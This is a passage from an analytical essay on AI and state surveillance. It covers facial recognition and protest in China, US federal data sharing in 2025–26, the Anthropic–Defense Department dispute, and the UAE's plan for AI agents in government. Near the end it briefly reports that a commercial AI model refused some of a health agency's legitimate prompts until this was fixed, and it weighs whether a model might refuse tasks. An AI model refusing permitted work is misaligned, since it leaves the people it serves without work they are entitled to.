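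A language model would matter more if the police used it to check their own staff. The officials who reported that every missing villager had been in his fields relied on nobody reading thousands of similar forms. A model could read them all, compare each one with the villager's phone records, and send a supervisor the names of officials whose answers looked copied.

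## Facial recognition and protest in China

Police across China have bought facial recognition software, which was one of many sources of data in Xinjiang. It compares faces in camera footage with photographs on file, so officers can identify people in a crowd without stopping anyone. Some critics argue that this makes protest easy to prevent, because people stay at home if they expect the police to identify them, and that AI therefore helps autocrats stay in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about protest.

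### Unrest and police purchases

The four economists measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It listed 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020, which they grouped into protests, demands and threats (of a boycott, for example). To track purchases, they searched almost 3 million Chinese government contracts for the names of 7,837 firms that make facial recognition software. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In a 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

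They then compared each prefecture, usually a city and its surrounding counties, with itself at other times. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 incidents), security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

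A fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for software, even if neither caused the other. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrumental variable, a method that economists also applied to Stasi informers. Rain can keep protesters at home and a destructive storm can bring them out, but the weather gives the police little other reason to buy facial recognition. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, such as thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere in China.

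The economists estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 when they used only the unrest that these conditions predicted. This range understates the uncertainty, because the procedure divides the data at random and the estimate varies with the division. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

### Did the purchases work?

It is harder to establish whether the software then reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most facial recognition could also have the most protests, even if it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether protest-prone weather raised unrest less in places where the police had bought more of it. In simplified form, they estimated:

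unrest = a × (police AI) + b × (protest-prone weather) + c × (police AI × protest-prone weather) + controls

"Police AI" here means all the facial recognition contracts that local security agencies had signed up to the previous quarter. If the software prevents protest, c should be negative. The estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, with everything measured in standard deviations. A separate calculation counted AI and surveillance cameras together:

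| What the police have bought | Effect of protest-prone weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Average amount of AI | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more AI | 0.69 |
| One standard deviation more AI and cameras together | 0.34 |

Extra AI thus cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and AI together with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, perhaps because footage is little use until software can search it. The basic result for AI alone is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but it is significant when the economists control for population.

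As a placebo test, they repeated the calculation with facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which should not deter protesters. If it had appeared to, the original result might have been due to some other feature of places that adopt new technology, such as better local government. The placebo estimate was −0.04, about a fifth the size of the original, and not statistically different from zero. Earlier unrest did not change the effect of the weather either.

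These tests make a coincidence less likely, but they do not show that facial recognition keeps a place free of unrest. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras had more unrest, presumably because the police install them where they expect trouble. Weather also matters most for protests that people are unsure about joining. A camera might deter someone who would stay at home because of rain, but it might not deter people who are angry enough to march in a storm.

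Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This suggests AI can ease the staff shortage that limited the Stasi. A facial recognition firm produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, in the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers.

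Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the police to buy software, the contracts help firms develop more of it, and the software helps the police prevent unrest. They did not test whether newer products prevent protest better than old ones, so the last step is partly an inference. They also say they do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI "(yet)".

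### Protests that never reach the news

The biggest doubt about these results is that they rely on news reports, which officials can censor. Suppose weather that favors protest raises the number of protests in each of two cities from 10 to 20, but officials in one city keep half of all protests out of the news. The database will show a rise of 10 in the uncensored city and 5 in the other. If police forces that buy facial recognition also get better at suppressing reports, the economists could have mistaken censorship for prevention.

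Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the study's counts closely match those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more politically sensitive than others. Censorship is therefore a less likely explanation, but it could still account for part of the effect. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and almost half were threats.

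### The calibration dilemma

To stop a protest before it starts, police have to predict who will organise it, whereas they can identify people already at a protest without making predictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that the need to predict forces rulers into a "calibration dilemma". A program gives each person a risk score, and someone must decide how high the score has to be before the police act. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but lets more opponents go undetected.

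Serious opponents are rare, so most of the people flagged are innocent, as in the example of a program searching for dissidents in East Germany. Suppose a region has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats to the government. A program detects 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 990 threats and flags 99,990 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 100 is a threat. The police can change the threshold, with results such as these (the rates for the low and high thresholds are invented):

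| Threshold | Threats detected | False alarm rate | Threats found | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 10% | 999 | 1 | 999,900 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 9,999 |

With the high threshold, the police miss 200 threats, and more than nine in ten of the people they flag are still innocent.

Anastasopoulos and Lian do not expect better AI to remove the dilemma. People change their behaviour once they know what the program detects, for example by using code words or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data by hiding incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

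Some experimental evidence suggests that repression makes data less useful to AI. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested an AI censor on Chinese data, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, because frightened people reveal less of what they think in their writing. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to say what they thought. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

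Still, Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they call the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". If everyone flagged at the middle threshold went through a second check with the same error rates, about 980 threats and 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged. This assumes the errors in the two checks are unrelated, which is unlikely if both use the same records. But a language model that reads a suspect's messages could provide some new information at little cost.

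The dilemma also matters less to a government that can punish innocent people without much risk to itself, as the Chinese government could in Xinjiang.

Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect or a photograph on file. In 2019, for instance, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested alone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his right to privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority.

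### The protests of 2022

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two kinds of error, tightening control at sensitive moments and then loosening it abruptly when people get angry. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is China's zero-Covid policy. A phone app gave people a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. The system sent some people into quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

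Officials seem to have abused China's COVID-19 health code system. In 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from rural banks in Henan province planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them from travelling.

That October, banners appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing with slogans against the "dictator". In November a fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, and many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for delaying the rescue. Protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor. On 7 December the government announced the biggest easing of its Covid rules since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters.

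This is weak evidence for the calibration dilemma. The health codes were designed to sort people by their supposed risk of infection, not to predict dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention that the policy was also straining the economy and the administration, so the government had other reasons to change course.

Surveillance did not prevent people from gathering to protest once they could see that many others shared their anger, much as in Leipzig in 1989. The authorities could still pursue individuals after the crowd had gone home.

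### Seeing is not enforcing

Lian (2026) adds in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not by itself make anyone obey. Autocrats still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Leipzig's acting party chief, for example, let the march of October 1989 go ahead.

Iran is a more recent example. After the protests that began there in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but many still defied it. The cameras did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, and the regime still needed armed men who were willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

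A ruler could also use AI to watch officials. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) warns that autocrats will use it to root out those who leak, delay or refuse to cooperate. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) gives the example of software that flags a change in an official's spending or meetings, and also discusses replacing officials with machines.

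Monitoring would probably work best against individuals, because a ruler can send one officer to arrest another who ignores an order. Software can also detect a whole regiment refusing to fire, but the ruler still needs other soldiers to put down the mutiny.

### More cameras and more protests

The number of recorded protests in China rose for several years. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) use this rise to question how well facial recognition prevents protest. They accept that surveillance may still prevent some dissent.

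Their figures come from the China Dissent Monitor, run by the American organisation Freedom House. According to Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), its researchers collect reports from news outlets, civil society groups and Chinese social media. It mainly covers protests in public places, but also includes some online dissent. The table combines figures from The Washington Times (2022), several issues by Freedom House (its 2024 figures, its annual totals and its issue for spring 2026) and the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026):

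| Period | Events recorded | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| June–September 2022 | 668 | |
| July–September 2024 | 937 | +27% |
| All of 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

The comment from Oslo appeared in June 2026, just before Freedom House reported the first of the two falls. Freedom House links these falls to much heavier censorship and warns that protests may not have become less common. That is plausible, but it means the argument cannot be settled from the figures. If censorship can lower the count while protests continue, better methods of finding protests could have contributed to the earlier rise.

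Even if protests became more common, facial recognition could still have prevented some. Suppose that without facial recognition a city would have had 100 protests one year and 160 the next, after a property developer ran out of money. If the technology prevented a quarter of the second year's protests, there would still be 120. Beraja and colleagues tried to estimate how many protests there would have been without the technology, which a count of protests cannot show. Their data also end in 2020, before the Monitor began.

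The economy probably explains much of the rise. In Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens*, Kevin Slaten, who leads the Monitor and co-wrote the Oslo comment, names unpaid wages, unfinished housing and confiscated land as common causes. Newtalk reports that protests over land and forced relocation increased about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, which Freedom House links to local governments' dependence on land sales. Workers led 44 per cent of the events in the third quarter of 2026, and homeowners 27 per cent.

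On 21 October 2026, nine building workers in the city of Shantou climbed to the top of a residential tower to demand unpaid wages. Facial recognition may do little to deter protesters like these, because they wanted to be noticed and their employer presumably knew their names already. Someone who wants to organise a movement against the Communist Party has much more to fear from facial recognition.

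Facial recognition seems to discourage some people from joining local protests, and it helps police find known individuals. But it does not remove the reasons for protest or reliably identify future organisers, and it did not prevent a nationwide movement in 2022. The CIVICUS Monitor (2026), which tracks civic freedoms worldwide, reports that protests occur in China but that the authorities quickly repress them.

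None of this research measures whether AI keeps the Party in power. The Party had ruled for more than six decades when the police began buying facial recognition on a large scale, and most of the protests in the Monitor are about wages, homes or land. Fewer local protests might make a national crisis less likely, but they could also leave the leadership unaware of discontent until it is too late to respond.

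### Selling surveillance abroad

AI may make a bigger difference in countries with weaker police states than China's. Carrozza and colleagues point out that China added its digital tools to a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that took decades to build. Governments without such a network can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package, often called a "safe city". Myanmar's military government has an obvious use for these packages, but Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested.

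Police contracts in China may help firms supply this market. Beraja and colleagues found that firms were about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in a place with recent unrest as after winning a contract with another public body there. However, their data include only 176 export deals by 7,837 firms, and they describe the evidence of sales to other autocracies as anecdotal.

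Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, argues that the main danger of AI under authoritarian rule is that governments can use it to suppress any protest. The experience of China and Iran suggests that this overstates what the technology can do. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argues that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide.

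Lian's argument suggests that weak states will gain less than they hope. They can buy the cameras, but they lack the local officials who knock on doors in China, and poorly paid police may ignore the alerts. However, a government with only a few dozen prominent opponents does not need to monitor everyone. It can load their photographs into the system and wait for a match, which is what facial recognition does best.

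Carrozza and colleagues conclude that AI on balance helps governments that are becoming more authoritarian, though they offer no measurements from importing countries comparable to those from China. They also warn that a facial recognition network is hard to remove once a government has connected it to a national identity database. An elected government might install one to catch thieves, and a later government might use it to identify protesters, much as the German occupiers took over the Dutch population register.

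## Federal data and surveillance in the United States, 2025–2026

An elected government can also use surveillance tools against people it wants to find or punish. Critics say the United States has done so since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, by joining records that federal agencies had kept separate. Congress wanted to keep such records separate when it passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. The Act forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without that person's written consent, but it has exceptions. For example, an agency's employees may see records they need for their work, and the agency may share records for a "routine use" that it has announced in advance and that fits the purpose for which it collected them.

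### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and to remove internal rules that blocked this access. It also required data from state programmes that receive federal money. An executive order cannot override a statute, so its effect depended on how broadly agencies and courts interpreted the exceptions in the Privacy Act.

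The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) already had access to many of the databases. Trump had created the team on his first day in office, and Elon Musk led it in practice until May. Its staff sought access to the Treasury's payment systems, federal employees' files, student loan records and the Social Security Administration's records on almost everyone in the country. The government argued that DOGE's staff counted as agency employees and needed the data to find fraud and modernise old systems.

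A federal judge in Maryland, Ellen Hollander, restricted access to the Social Security data that spring because the government had not explained why DOGE needed records that identified people. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the access resume while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. In August an appeals court lifted similar limits at the Treasury, the Education Department and the federal personnel office. These rulings applied only while the lawsuits continued and did not settle whether DOGE's access was legal.

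Later disclosures gave the critics better evidence than they had in court. In August 2025 Charles Borges, Social Security's chief data officer, complained that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent security checks. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to Hollander's court. It acknowledged that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that Social Security had not approved, and that one of them had signed an agreement with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. By then DOGE no longer existed as a central body, but some of its staff had moved into permanent posts at the agencies.

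### Finding people to deport

Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) long assured them that their returns were confidential. Congress had tightened the secrecy of tax returns in 1976, after President Nixon tried to use them against his opponents. One exception lets the IRS help with criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to use this exception to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), on the basis that staying in the country after a final deportation order can be a crime. ICE asked for the addresses of some 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS gave it about 47,000.

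The exception that lets the IRS share taxpayer data with investigators requires them to supply the person's name and address, so it covers only people they have already identified. But ICE wanted the data largely because it did not know where people lived. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing in November 2025. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,700 times by releasing addresses without checking that ICE had supplied an address for the person. The same month, an appeals court hearing a separate case declined to block the data-sharing agreement itself.

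ICE had more success getting data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In July 2025 it gained access to data on about 79 million members. After a group of states sued, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of their residents' data, but in December he let ICE have basic details such as addresses and immigration status from January 2026. He thought these details were clearly covered by immigration law, which requires agencies to hand over information about the identity and location of noncitizens. He kept the block on medical information and on data about citizens and permanent residents.

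The government also rebuilt SAVE, a system officials had used since the 1980s to check whether individual immigrants qualified for benefits. In 2025 it connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload whole voter lists for free. It relied on a law requiring the immigration service to answer other agencies' questions about a person's status. The League of Women Voters and others sued under the Privacy Act, but in November 2025 a judge declined to suspend the changes while the case continued.

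Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE that autumn and found 2,724 possible noncitizens, or about one voter in 6,600. In Travis County, which includes Austin, about a quarter of those flagged had already shown the state proof of citizenship. Social Security's records are often out of date for people who became citizens after getting their number. A citizen who is wrongly flagged can be required to produce documents by a deadline, but does not automatically lose their vote.

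ICE bought software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to use such data. In April 2025 the agency added about $30 million to an existing contract to pay for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help select people for deportation and track those who left on their own. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, provides a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the health department. ICE relied on its general powers to enforce immigration law, and the main lawsuits challenged the supply of data rather than the software.

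### Fraud, law enforcement and purpose

The government's argument about fraud has some merit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Separate databases are part of the reason. When Social Security let the Treasury check payments against its full list of deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered $31 million in five months. But that check needs only a name, a Social Security number and a date of death, so it is a good argument for many narrow comparisons but not for giving a small team copies of everything.

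The government defends sending taxpayers' addresses to ICE as part of its duty to enforce immigration law, since this sharing also has little to do with fraud. Chhabria's ruling shows that Congress did authorise some of this sharing, and Trump had campaigned on mass deportation. Critics answer that people gave the state this information for another purpose, often under a promise of secrecy, and that some will now avoid filing taxes or seeing a doctor. They also worry that once agencies have joined the records, a president who wants to investigate protesters or donors will need only a new query, much as the occupiers of the Netherlands needed only to give the clerks a new instruction.

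Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, adds that earlier American surveillance was less dangerous than it looked, because nobody could analyse everything the agencies collected. When Congress asked the National Security Agency what its mass collection programme had achieved, the agency could point only to one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Language models can analyse the data that previously went unread. In Ball's hypothetical example, a government uses existing technology to match bought data with anonymous social media accounts and identify the organisers of a protest before it begins.

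### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute over this kind of analysis began in the autumn of 2025 between the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

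The two sides seemed to agree on surveillance. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But that agreement depends on what counts as mass surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain someone's past locations from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI can assemble such purchases into a full picture of anyone's life, and that this is legal only because the law has not caught up. He was therefore asking for a limit that Congress had not enacted.

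The government objected to a company setting that limit. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, argued that a supplier may decline the government's business but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is part of military systems. This objection is serious because nobody elected Anthropic. Others doubted the company's consistency. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed out that Anthropic supplied Claude to the government through Palantir, whose software ICE used to track down migrants.

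On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He threatened otherwise to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions, or to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic refused. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either restriction. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

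Anthropic sued in two courts because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the department had labelled it a risk under two different statutes. The courts disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the bans in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, and a senior official told Anthropic the day after the department finalised the label that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the department could simply choose another supplier.
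- In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas had called such models unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao had called them a "fundamental black box".

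The Washington ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but it did not revive the wider bans that Lin had struck down. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

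Even if Anthropic wins, its restriction would be a weak protection against surveillance. Lin found that the company could not see what the department did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restriction. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A law against assembling purchased data on Americans would bind every supplier.

### Six systems in six countries

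Sania and colleagues asked whether AI systems in democracies share features with those in autocracies. They defined authoritarianism as a set of practices rather than a type of regime, so a democracy can engage in it too. They used news investigations, audits, procurement notices and leaked documents to follow six systems through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that could support authoritarian practices, such as punishing people in advance or weakening oversight.

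| System | Country | Purpose | Example of what they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits useless |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide freedom to decide when use is proportionate |
| Slimme Check | Netherlands | Selects welfare applications for checks | Tests wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
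| Lavender | Israel | Recommends military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Flags people in Xinjiang | Simple rules turned joined data into detentions |
| Sfera | Russia | Takes payment by face on the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain people before public holidays |

The Israeli army disputes the account of Lavender and says that its analysts verify each target against international law.

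Sania and colleagues had expected the features to differ by type of regime, but several recurred across regime types: heavy reliance on automation, merged data, the use of civilian records by police or soldiers, gaps in the law, staff who ignored safeguards, and harm to protected groups. None of these requires very advanced AI.

Flock is the least centralised of the six. Its cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates so that users can search for a vehicle later. Police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations in more than 6,000 cities run their own cameras, and many share the results. According to Sania and colleagues, informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws that restrict the use of plate data. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman, giving the reason that she had had an abortion.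 The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. A single search could still cover the country, and nobody was clearly responsible for misuse, even though dividing data among many holders is the usual remedy for the risks of central databases.

Six cases cannot show that the type of regime makes no difference. Sania and colleagues chose only systems that already fitted a category such as surveillance or predictive policing and had enough public documentation in English, so they were likely to find worrying features in all of them. They acknowledge that the systems differ greatly in scale and purpose and that the results do not generalise. Listing shared features also groups a biased welfare check with a system that selects people to kill. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that the results differ by regime. Features that served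 information control and pre-emptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while hollow safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones.

The study also left the restraints on such systems to later work, although democracies probably differ most from authoritarian states in those restraints. Slimme Check is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally shut down. American judges ordered the IRS to stop sharing addresses, which no court in Xinjiang could have done for a flagged Uyghur. The same tools can serve authoritarian practices in a democracy, but people there have more ways to find out and object.

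### Officials who can say no

Some of those ways depend on civil servants, whom the sociologist Paul du Gay defended in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000), partly in answer to Bauman. He argued that following procedure and setting aside one's own enthusiasms is a demanding form of ethics. A good official gives ministers frank advice, carries out their lawful decisions whatever party they belong to, and refuses to use the office to favour the ministers' friends or hurt their enemies. On this view, the Nazis purged the civil service in 1933 because they needed to get rid of officials who might have followed the old rules.

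American officials objected in 2025 to plans to widen access to federal data, but they delayed these plans by weeks at most. David Lebryk, the senior career official at the Treasury, left after a dispute over DOGE's access to the payment systems. Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, left over access to its records. Her replacement, Leland Dudek, was an employee the agency had put on leave for helping DOGE. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, resigned after the agreement with ICE.

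Du Gay's argument does not require giving officials a veto, and supporters of the president would add that voters did not elect Lebryk or King. But officials rarely give frank advice when they lose their jobs for it. About 300,000 federal employees left in 2025, far more than the government hired. A rule issued in February 2026 made it easier to dismiss people in roughly 50,000 posts that influence policy. The administration says the rule makes officials accountable to the elected president and still forbids loyalty tests.

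Replacing officials with software can preserve some restraints. A few lines of code could have rejected each ICE request that lacked an address, and more reliably than a tired clerk. But such a check would last only as long as the people in charge wanted it, and if they removed it, the software could not resign or complain to Congress as an official could. The public learned about the copied Social Security records because Borges, an official who understood the system, was willing to report the copying.

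Katsas's opinion also raises the possibility that software might refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model that declined to compile files on protesters would do part of what du Gay wants from an official. But the company that trained the model would decide what it refused, and could change this without telling the public. An official's duties come from public law, and a court can review whether the official met them.

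A government could also require software to log every search and have independent staff read the logs. In the United States, the inspectors general who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies were already suited to this work. Trump dismissed at least 17 of them in the first week of his second term. A judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

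## The United Arab Emirates' plan for government by AI agents

Officials can refuse an order, delay it or report it to the public, as Borges did at the Social Security Administration. Some political scientists worry that AI agents could free rulers from depending on such officials. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) seems a natural place to look for this effect, because its government promised in April 2026 to hand half of its work to AI agents within two years.

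The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. The ruler of Abu Dhabi serves as federal president and the ruler of Dubai as prime minister. Political parties are illegal, and the rulers appoint half of the 40 members of an assembly that can only advise. Because the rulers face so few other restraints, it matters more whether officials cooperate with them.

### Half the government in two years

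The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the plan on 23 April 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations will use AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes his post saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The president's brother, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, oversees the project, and the government will judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt the technology.

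The announcement does not explain how the government will measure the 50 per cent. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million transactions through 1,633 digital services in the past year. The government could move 817 rarely used services, just over half the total, to AI agents and say that it had reached its target, although most transactions would be unaffected. It could also count a service as soon as an agent helps people fill in the form, even if an official still decides the case. Ministers who want a good assessment have a reason to choose the easiest definition, much as Soviet managers made whatever counted most towards their targets.

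Officials have also described the role of people in different ways. In April the prime minister spoke of AI working "without human intervention". In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents for strategy and policy. The senior official Huda Al Hashimi summed up the approach there as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The Arabic wording is also milder, with the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) calling the technology "assistant AI" where English reports say "agentic AI". None of these phrases specifies which decisions a person must approve.

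### What exists so far

By early December 2026 the government had announced far more than it had put into use:

| Part of the plan | Cabinet approval or launch | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First list of services | 18 May | Approved in four broad categories |
| Training for 80,000 federal employees | 18 May | Partnerships with nine technology companies launched in late November |
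| AI adviser for the cabinet | 2 September | Approved for use |
| Mira, an AI assistant for the public | 23 November | Due to start in March 2027 |
| FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents | 25 November | First 17 partners named |

The four categories on the first list are services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. These could include almost anything a government does for people. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) gives a more specific list for Mira, which will begin with residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. The government wants all its services on Mira by the end of 2027.

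People will tell Mira what they need in their own language, and it will find the right agency, collect information the government already holds and prepare the documents. For someone whose residence permit is about to expire, this could save several visits to government websites. But the announcement leaves open whether Mira, or another agent behind it, could also refuse the permit. This matters because almost nine in ten residents are foreigners, and someone who loses a permit may also lose a job and a home.

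The cabinet's adviser, a set of 32 AI assistants, is closer to the centre of power. The assistants analyse policies and proposed laws, recommend changes, and check whether ministers' decisions have taken effect. A prime minister with such a system would depend less on ministries' reports on their own progress, unless its data also come from them.

The strategy approved in November adds numerical targets. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the government wants to halve the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies, and to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90 per cent. The second target is unclear, because an office that gets 95 per cent of cases right cannot get 90 per cent more of them right, though it could make 90 per cent fewer mistakes.

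The prime minister promised to train every federal employee and said the aim was faster and cheaper services, which many residents would probably welcome. The government has not presented the plan as a way to get rid of officials. The plan shows that a monarchy wants AI to do officials' work, but it doesn't yet show that the monarchy can manage without them.

Albania's AI "minister" is probably a smaller change than the UAE's plan to give software the work of thousands of ordinary officials, though it sounds more radical. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave this title to a chatbot called Diella and said it would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people use the government's website, and the decree that created the post made Rama responsible for it. That December a court put the head of the agency that had developed Diella under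 house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

### Able subordinates or loyal ones

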